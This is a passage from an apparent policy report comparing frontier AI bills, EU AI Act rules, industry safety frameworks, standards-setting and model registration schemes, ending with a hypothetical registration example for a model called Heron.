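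The two bills differ most over how the government would stop a dangerous model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could issue a provisional order as soon as a preliminary review found an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the department would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, no court could intervene except on constitutional grounds. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model. The judge would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

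Some of the criticism applies to both bills. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's bill would let the government act only against a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. FRONTIER uses the same thresholds, though it covers more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The article also objects that Commerce is the only agency that could halt a model. FRONTIER likewise makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

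The best defence of the draft is that Anthropic had good reason to distrust the executive branch. The Pentagon had banned its products in February, and the June export order had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, argued that a hostile president could most easily abuse the powers of rule-making and emergency shutdown. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz instead interprets the draft's approach to these powers as a sign that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules on anyone.

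Distrust of the White House would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not the limits on the states. State courts are outside the president's control and would be a useful backstop if federal officials failed to act. Calvin argued that these limits would probably make it harder to obtain a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. The limits also fit badly with Anthropic's position in June that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so failed the company's own condition for overriding state law.

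Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics a few days later. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino made four points:

- The language on state law would change. It should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.
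- Courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power.
- The damage threshold came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider it.
- The company was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

He also said that Anthropic had updated its ideas after the summer's incidents, for example by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model. In July, FRONTIER had already allowed the Secretary to do that. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

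The draft is fairly good evidence of intent, though it is not capture because no legislature has adopted it. Anthropic wanted a federal law that had weaker enforcement than the leading bill in Congress and displaced stronger state powers. It may have had defensible reasons, and public criticism led it to promise changes within days. Cimino also said the text translated existing proposals and left out some of what the company would like to see passed, so the company's final position may be stronger.

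### Three attempts to override the states

Weak federal rules could do the most damage through pre-emption. A weak federal law adds to existing protections if it leaves states free to regulate, but if it pre-empts state law, it can leave the public with less protection than before, and only Congress could then repair it.

Some of the industry openly wanted this trade. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws for companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership. The House then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, supporters cut it to five years in an attempted compromise before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic annoyed the White House by lobbying against the moratorium.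 A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The administration then tried to pre-empt state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and that in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. This case meets more of the proof standard than most,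 because a developer took a documented step aimed at the law and the law became weaker soon afterwards. But the federal government sued too, and the original act dealt mainly with biased decisions in areas such as hiring, so the case offers little evidence about frontier safety. Bullock calls the replacement more business-friendly, which could also mean that the first version was clumsy.

The third congressional attempt at pre-emption, the Great American AI Act, offered the states' defenders more in return than the first two. The discussion draft of June 2026 would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It would also have created federal audits by licensed evaluators and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Rep. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, told MeriTalk that the alternative was a "patchwork of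 fifty different state laws" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

Bullock considered this the best federal framework proposed up to that point but thought it would do more harm than good if it passed unchanged. His objection depended on how a court would read "specifically regulating". California once banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had handled inhumanely. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it effectively regulated their operations, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law could be pre-empted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained a model. Bullock expected the draft to override parts of Texas's AI law, including a ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He would accept federal disclosure, audit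 and incident rules that replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

FRONTIER came close to that in July by limiting pre-emption to those three subjects. On its face, a state could still require a shutdown capability or forbid the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done. But the July text has no expiry date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes it as a three-year provision, but that limit belonged to the June draft. Another clause let the Commerce Department raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so the department could have reduced the number of companies covered but not increased it.

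Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told Keith's panel that conflicting state requirements cost small businesses most. That is true of some subjects, such as age checks, but much less so of frontier safety, where only three states have laws, with very similar texts. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires the auditor Illinois requires would meet most of the requirements of all three. Bullock's argument for federal rules is stronger because it rests on capacity. Illinois can order an audit, but only a federal agency is likely to have the staff to define a good one and punish bad auditors.

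In November, Trahan changed her position to "floor preemption", under which a federal rule displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force. A federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, for example, would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The Democratic victory in November made this easier, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 when Republicans controlled it. So far, the companies and officials seeking to remove state power have mostly failed in Congress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry has captured it. Their influence is clearer in the states, where the laws that would have survived were already mild.

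### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European record is older and better documented. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It set strict requirements for systems with high-risk purposes such as hiring or policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models. In 2022, governments in the EU Council began to discuss extending the high-risk requirements to models that other firms could build into such systems. Under that change, if a startup bought access to GPT-3 to sort job applications, it would share the work of complying with OpenAI.

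In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even though customers could use it for high-risk purposes. The company also opposed a proposal to treat as high-risk any system that generated text or images a person might take for human work, and said that a duty to label such content would be enough. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023. Documents collected by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Google and Microsoft had likewise argued that the duties for high-risk systems should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use.

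The Parliament's June 2023 version was stricter and gave developers of foundation models binding duties of their own. During the final negotiations that November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The December compromise kept binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

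| Request | Result in the final act |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | Granted |
| Label generated content instead of treating the systems as high-risk | Granted |
| Put the high-risk duties on those who apply the model | Mostly granted, but developers must give them technical information |
| Rely on codes of conduct without binding duties (three governments) | Refused |

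The documents prove that OpenAI made specific requests and that the final act matches several of them, but not that the requests caused the match. The Commission had designed the act around uses from the start, and a drafter who had never met OpenAI might have refused to treat every text generator as high-risk, since that would have put a tool for writing birthday cards in the same class as one that screens job applicants. A lawyer could sensibly prefer separate rules for models, because a model's developer can't assess a hospital's or an employer's use of it.

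The choice of baseline matters as much as the cause. The developers gained some relief compared with the Parliament's text, but they face binding duties and possible fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue that weren't in the Commission's original proposal. The clearest loss to the public would be a risk that the Council's 2022 approach covered and the final act makes nobody responsible for. A developer has no general duty under the act to test a model for dangerous capabilities if the model is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission hasn't designated it as a systemic risk. A hazard that arises before anyone applies such a model to a high-risk use could therefore be one such risk.

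## How a company's own practice becomes the standard

A rule that requires what a company already does can favour that company, even if the rule isn't especially strict or weak, because rivals have to change their methods and the company doesn't. This can happen when legislators write a company's practice into law, when a standards committee builds on it, or when so many others adopt a company's technology that it is hard to avoid. Market adoption involves no government decision, so it is not regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it, but it can produce a similar advantage.

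### From company policy to state law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It described levels of dangerous capability, the tests that would show whether a model had reached one, and the precautions each level required. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Governments turned the practice into a pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. By CSIS's count, 20 companies signed, promising to publish a framework, to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risk they could not keep below that point. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a law based on published frameworks and offered it to state, federal and international legislators. California enacted SB 53 two months later, and New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

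SB 53 lists the topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, tests its models, reduces risks and secures the trained parameters against theft. The company decides what the framework says on each topic, and the state has no power to reject a poor one.

Companies in other industries also write their own safety plans. American meat plants have had to do so since the late 1990s, identifying where contamination could occur and how they will prevent it. But federal inspectors work in those plants and can stop production if a plan is inadequate. SB 53's weakness is that it has no equivalent check. Governments had been asking for such policies since 2023, so the companies were not the only source of the idea.

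### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The early 2025 version defined this as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version, published that September, removed the 2x example and the dates, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels.

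Suppose that from 2020 to 2024 researchers took a year to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Under the old wording, an AI that cut this to about six months would have been a clear example of meeting the threshold. Under the new wording, outsiders can't tell whether nine months would be enough, or whether a faster year such as 2025 now counts as part of the historical rate. If it does, the threshold rises as research speeds up. The "2x" was only an example, so removing it may not have changed what DeepMind would do in practice. But DeepMind also removed the dates, which had set a fixed baseline.

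*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Including them, weakenings made up slightly under half of all changes.

Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed the changes in their own accounts of the revisions. In the eight revisions that came with an account, the accounts omitted 30% of material changes and mentioned another 34% only in general terms, without saying what had changed. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than weakening it. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Readers can, however, check examples such as DeepMind's against the published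 texts.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The developer need not list each change. The EU's code of practice calls for a changelog, which can still be quite general. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up comparison for most revisions to its framework, but not for the largest, which dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally.

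Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. If one developer commits to stopping at a specific test score and another commits to "responding appropriately", the state can realistically catch only the first breaking its commitment. Since its second version, OpenAI's framework has also let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI announced this clause, and it may be reasonable, since holding back alone might not make the public safer. But it lets a careless competitor lower the standard that the law holds OpenAI to.

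### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU often writes broad requirements into law and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how a harmonised standard acquires its legal effect:

1. The Commission asks the official standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
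2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
3. Anyone can comment on the draft through a national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
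5. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers.

No company has to use the standard, but one that chooses another method must show that its method satisfies the law. Most will prefer to follow the standard and be presumed to comply. For example, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. A provider can design its own and defend it to a regulator, or follow the standard EN 18286.

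EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The risk management standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft when it went out for comment in May. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents from the committee in 2026 and 35 in preparation, but some of the published documents are technical reports with no legal effect.

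The committee was supposed to finish by April 2025, but the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts skip the formal vote if the earlier consultation was positive, and to leave comments from that consultation for the next version. A month later, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the late standards "a key factor" in the delay of those rules.

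Companies therefore gained time because a committee on which they are well represented was slow, but this doesn't show that they slowed it on purpose. The committee's secretariat, in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), attributes the delay to technical complexity, the search for consensus, and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard.

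### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members' employers, and even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part.

| Sector | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
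| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among them. The Commission relies on a different count, a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Both counts are weak. The campaigners found 78 people from corporations and consultancies, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at over 300 experts, so those 78 would be about a quarter of it. People who advertise their committee work online may also be more likely to work in industry. The questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public, and a consultant with corporate clients might answer as an independent expert.

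The number of people a company sends matters because the working groups decide by consensus. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with a blank page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. A smaller competitor may have no policy to submit and no staff to send to the working groups.

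The Commission has at least once rejected a standard that would have suited companies already using it. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable for the AI Act because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. A representative of small businesses also leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply its rules for expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency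 and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models came late in the negotiations and had a short deadline, so the EU used a code of practice instead of waiting for a harmonised standard. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the process, which began in September 2024.

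Companies had no vote, but they had better access than civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, reports that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups mostly took part in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were possible. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, and those stakeholders did have more participants.

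The drafts provide evidence that is missing for most AI rules. The second draft required developers to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for this to become optional, and the third draft, of March 2025, made it optional. That draft also weakened the copyright provisions that the companies opposed. Instead of having to check datasets obtained from others, developers had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

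The requests came before the changes and matched them, so it is plausible that the companies had influence. The chairs also had a legal reason to agree to the request about discrimination. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants. The copyright change is harder to explain this way, because the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy. An investigation of successful lobbying is likely to miss some requests that the chairs refused.

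The companies had further leverage because the code was voluntary. It would have been useless without major signatories, and one civil society participant said the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Washington also applied pressure. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

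The final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

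Signing the code reduces paperwork, and the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow it. Other developers must show compliance in other ways, and regulators are likely to compare their methods with the code's. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that signatories joined a task force to coordinate on guidance and technical developments. The Commission's AI Office leads the task force, which first met in January 2026. Newcomers can join by signing the code, but they will have missed its drafting.

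### OpenAI's plan for international standards

In a July 2026 article in the Financial Times, Sam Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" to set accepted standards. The forum would also make the technology available to the countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to American models would then be a reason to accept American-led rules.

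That September, Lehane expanded on the idea, calling for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, keeping humans in control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. He argued that the United States must establish credible standards at home to lead abroad. He also wanted the leading developers to begin writing industry standards at once, with or without government support, but said these should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

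OpenAI's plan connects these proposals in stages. Its June blueprint asked Congress to turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, a process it calls "reverse federalism", as the Institute for Security and Technology explains. In July, Lehane (2026) described this in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as the groundwork for a global framework. If every stage succeeded without adding stricter requirements, the practice of developers writing their own frameworks, which Anthropic began in 2023, would become an international norm.

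Other governments would have reasons to resist, particularly the EU, whose code covers more kinds of harm. But a country without its own testing institute might accept the American version because it has no alternative. International standards also have a benefit, since a model that escapes its developer's control can do damage in any country. Whether OpenAI's plan serves the public therefore depends on who can change the standards after the companies hand them over.

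OpenAI is well placed to take part in setting standards. In June 2026 it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists eight other standards bodies and industry groups it participates in, including the international committee on AI standards. A start-up with one policy employee can't follow all nine. Conrad Stosz, the former head of CAISI, says in the Los Angeles Times that the companies want to set the terms of their own audits and choose their evaluators instead of asking for more government oversight. That is not quite fair to OpenAI, whose blueprint asks for a stronger CAISI, but his concern about who sets the terms also applies to industry-led standards.

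### The Model Context Protocol

Some standards spread without official involvement. An AI model needs a connection to other software before it can look up an order or change a calendar entry, and developers used to build each connection separately. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. A business sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the actions it offers, such as finding an order by its number. The AI application passes this list to the model and, when the model chooses an action, sends the server a request in the standard format.

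A shared protocol saves more work as the number of applications and services grows. Connecting 10 AI applications to 500 services separately would require 5,000 pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 510. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, though Anthropic, a competitor, had developed it. That December, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, runs the new foundation.

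Since the transfer, Anthropic can no longer withdraw MCP, charge for it, or change its terms alone, so competitors can build on it with less fear. Anthropic still has a head start and influence over the design. The people who already maintained MCP, some of them Anthropic employees, kept responsibility for its technical direction, and engineers who have worked on a protocol from the beginning usually understand its next version first.

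This advantage is probably small. Competitors adopted MCP before the transfer, and the protocol lowers one barrier to entry, because a newcomer that supports it can connect to hundreds of existing services without persuading each provider to build something new. MCP may help the companies with the most popular applications more than its inventor, because they gain the same connections and have more users.

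Control over MCP's revisions would be worth much more if a government required MCP in its contracts or a regulator wrote one version into a safety rule. If the next version then required an expensive identity check that Anthropic's products already had, competitors would have to pay to add it to keep selling to the government. A useful test of the foundation's independence would be whether its members have ever adopted a change that Anthropic opposed.

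### Whether only the developers know enough

The strongest defence of company involvement is that officials can't write workable rules without it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments and the public know largely what companies have chosen to disclose, and that company employees bound to secrecy may be the only people who can answer some questions about the models. A legislator without company help could easily write a test that every model passes, or one that measures nothing dangerous.

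Developers' private knowledge is a good reason to consult them but not to let them decide, because it also makes selective advice harder to spot. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the companies' expertise inform federal rules while government keeps the final authority. It argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them".

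California's expert panel published a draft in March 2025, received over 60 responses, and then decided what to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. The European standards committee has nearly the opposite arrangement, with company experts helping to draft the text while officials advise without a vote.

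Companies can influence a standard even when they have no vote on it. Independent chairs wrote the EU's code, but companies could influence it through private workshops and by threatening not to sign. California's panel could publish its report without the companies' agreement, although legislators could later ignore its advice. Officials who want to hear from developers without depending on them therefore need to give critics the same access, publish the requests developers make, and have some power to act if developers refuse to cooperate.

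Regulators also need staff who can check what developers tell them. In February 2025 the European Commission assigned about a dozen officials to review all the draft AI standards, and the officials found problems with the scope and detail of the requirements. A government can hire people with the expertise to review a written standard, but checking a developer's claim that its model can't help build a weapon also takes access to the model, which the developer controls unless the law requires otherwise.

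## What model registration is and how it differs from licensing

Registration is a legal duty to tell a government agency about a model and provide specified information about it, without having to pass any test. Licensing is a legal duty to obtain government approval before training, using or releasing a model. If officials do nothing, a developer that has registered its model can still release it the same day, while a developer that needs a licence has to wait.

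Governments already register cars, pesticides, share offerings and doctors. Hadfield calls the result legibility, James Scott's term for how much a state can see of what it governs. Early states mapped land and imposed surnames partly to collect taxes. Registers have also restricted competition, as when medieval guilds kept lists of who could practise a trade and their members shared the gains from keeping others out. An AI register could restrict competition in this way only if officials could refuse an entry, which would make it a licensing scheme.

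### From voluntary disclosure to a licence

| Rule | What a developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing, though it may share what it likes | Trump's testing scheme of June 2026 |
| Public transparency | Publish stated information | Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 |
| Notification | Tell an agency about an event, such as an accident or a large training run | Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed |
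| Registration | Keep an up-to-date entry with an agency in order to operate legally | FRONTIER Act of July 2026, for companies |
| Mandatory standards | Meet set requirements | SAFE AI Act |
| Licensing | Get approval first | MONITOR Act |

Most laws mix these duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which combine publication with notification. A notification reports one event, while a registration is a standing entry that other duties can depend on, such as a customer's duty to buy only registered models.

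*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed design that Hadfield co-wrote, distinguishes standards, which set out how companies must carry out an activity, from licences, which determine who may carry it out at all. Officials can enforce a standard after a product is on sale, without necessarily withdrawing it. The proposed register includes neither standards nor licences, because in 2024 the science of testing AI was too immature for officials to know what to require.

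Trump's testing scheme is legally voluntary, but the launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 shows why critics call it de facto licensing. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. In August, five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that a rigorous review process needed a statute. One of them, Adam Schiff, introduced the MONITOR Act four months later.

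### Where the December bills fall

MONITOR is a licensing bill because a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE AI would set safety standards that models must meet and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues explain in their comparison of the three bills.

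They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills, although only MONITOR requires approval. A licence that officials grant to everyone who fills in the form would protect the public less than an enforced standard. SAFE AI would also put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, a control on development that approval at release doesn't provide.

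The comparison mentions no register in any of the three bills, though it is too short to rule one out. MONITOR would still produce a list of models, since officials would need to know about a model to approve it. The earlier FRONTIER Act contained a registration duty. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, it would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would give the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company would have to name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company would name only owners of at least 50%. The department would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

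*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. But the statement would not name any models. The bill separately requires a public report on each new model, covering its release date, intended uses and risk assessments. Neither document would have to give the computing power used in training, the number of parameters or the sources of the data.

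A company that trained enormous models but sold almost nothing also wouldn't have to register, because the definition of a large developer requires both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or about 1% of the roughly $900,000 a day that a company just meeting the spending test would spend on AI. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the duty to register.

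It is not settled whether this register will survive. Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

### The 2023 proposal and its 2026 restatement

The best-known plan for registering models themselves is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar then ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018, which is relevant in a debate about industry influence, though OpenAI's next model would have been among the first the plan covered.

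They proposed that any developer wanting to deploy a model in the country should register it if its capabilities were near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then the most capable model. Hadfield explained in 2026 that this threshold marked the point where governments could no longer follow the technology, and was not an estimate of where danger begins. She expected it to move as models advanced.

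The developer would disclose how much computing power it used to train the model, how many parameters the model has, and the amount, type and source of the training data. It would also describe its own tests and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The parameters and data files themselves would stay with the company. The government would not prescribe any tests, so a developer that had run none could register by truthfully saying so. Developers would face penalties for incomplete or dishonest entries.

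Only the government would see these disclosures. A public list of data sources and training methods would reveal trade secrets to competitors. McKernon and colleagues add that publishing some training techniques could help careless or malicious developers build dangerous models. Hadfield compares confidential registration to tax, where officials see commercial details without publishing them. The EU's draft AI Act at the time would have put details of such models in a public database. A confidential register would still be an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments, so the 2023 plan proposed a highly secure office, possibly in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department.

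Enforcement would work mainly through customers. The 2023 plan would have barred companies, individuals and governments from using unregistered models. Hadfield's 2026 version narrows this to commercial buyers, who would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered, as employers do for failing to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. This duty on buyers lets the scheme reach foreign developers. A developer with no office in the United States could ignore an American fine, but its American customers would have to stop buying its models.

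If buyers must check a model's registration, officials can stop most commercial use by suspending the registration, which Hadfield calls an off-switch. The 2023 proposal mentioned removal from the register only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. The 2026 version would give officials a much larger power by letting them suspend a registration when they detected "significant enough risks". Hadfield does not say how serious a risk must be or who would decide, and any rule that settled these questions would amount to a safety standard that applies after release.

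### The 2024 design

McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a list of fields and thresholds.

| Information | Hadfield's versions | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Amount, nature and sources | Amount, type and provenance |
| Tests and known capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Company's legal identity and contacts | Not listed | Yes |
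| Whether the weights are open | Not listed | Yes |
| Architecture and hardware | Not listed, though the 2023 version asked for training methods | General description |
| Security of the model | Not listed | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | Not listed | Yes |

McKernon and colleagues intended their 2024 design to be "minimal". It requires more information than that word suggests, but a careful developer would already have most of it. The government would run the register itself and fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply.

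A model would have to be on the register if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It learned from at least 10^14 tokens, the word fragments that models process.
- It has at least 10^12 parameters active while running.
- Its training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had shown that it could make such harm easier.

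The last condition covers small specialist models that a single compute threshold would miss. The others use size as a stand-in for risk, much as European chemicals law does by requiring companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model at its public release, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. American companies in other industries must register earlier. They register a new drug before clinical trials, a pesticide before manufacture, and a nuclear facility from the design stage. Following these examples would mean registering a model before or during training, but a developer can't report final computing use or test results that early, and would have to file entries for many experiments it never released. McKernon and colleagues also considered the quarterly reports that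 the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 a constant burden with little gain in information.

### One model from training to suspension

Suppose a company called Northgate finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Heron is above the compute threshold, but Northgate doesn't have to register it yet under the 2024 design because nobody outside the company can use it. Northgate spends two months testing it.

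On 1 May the company files an entry. The company reports that its tests found little risk that Heron would help with biological weapons, and that it did not test whether Heron could attack a water plant's control systems. Officials check that the entry is complete but don't judge whether the model is safe. They issue a registration number, and Northgate releases Heron that afternoon. Under MONITOR, the company would have needed approval first.

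An insurer then decides to use Heron to process claims. The insurer's software sends the number to the registry and gets back the word "valid", without seeing any of Northgate's confidential entry.

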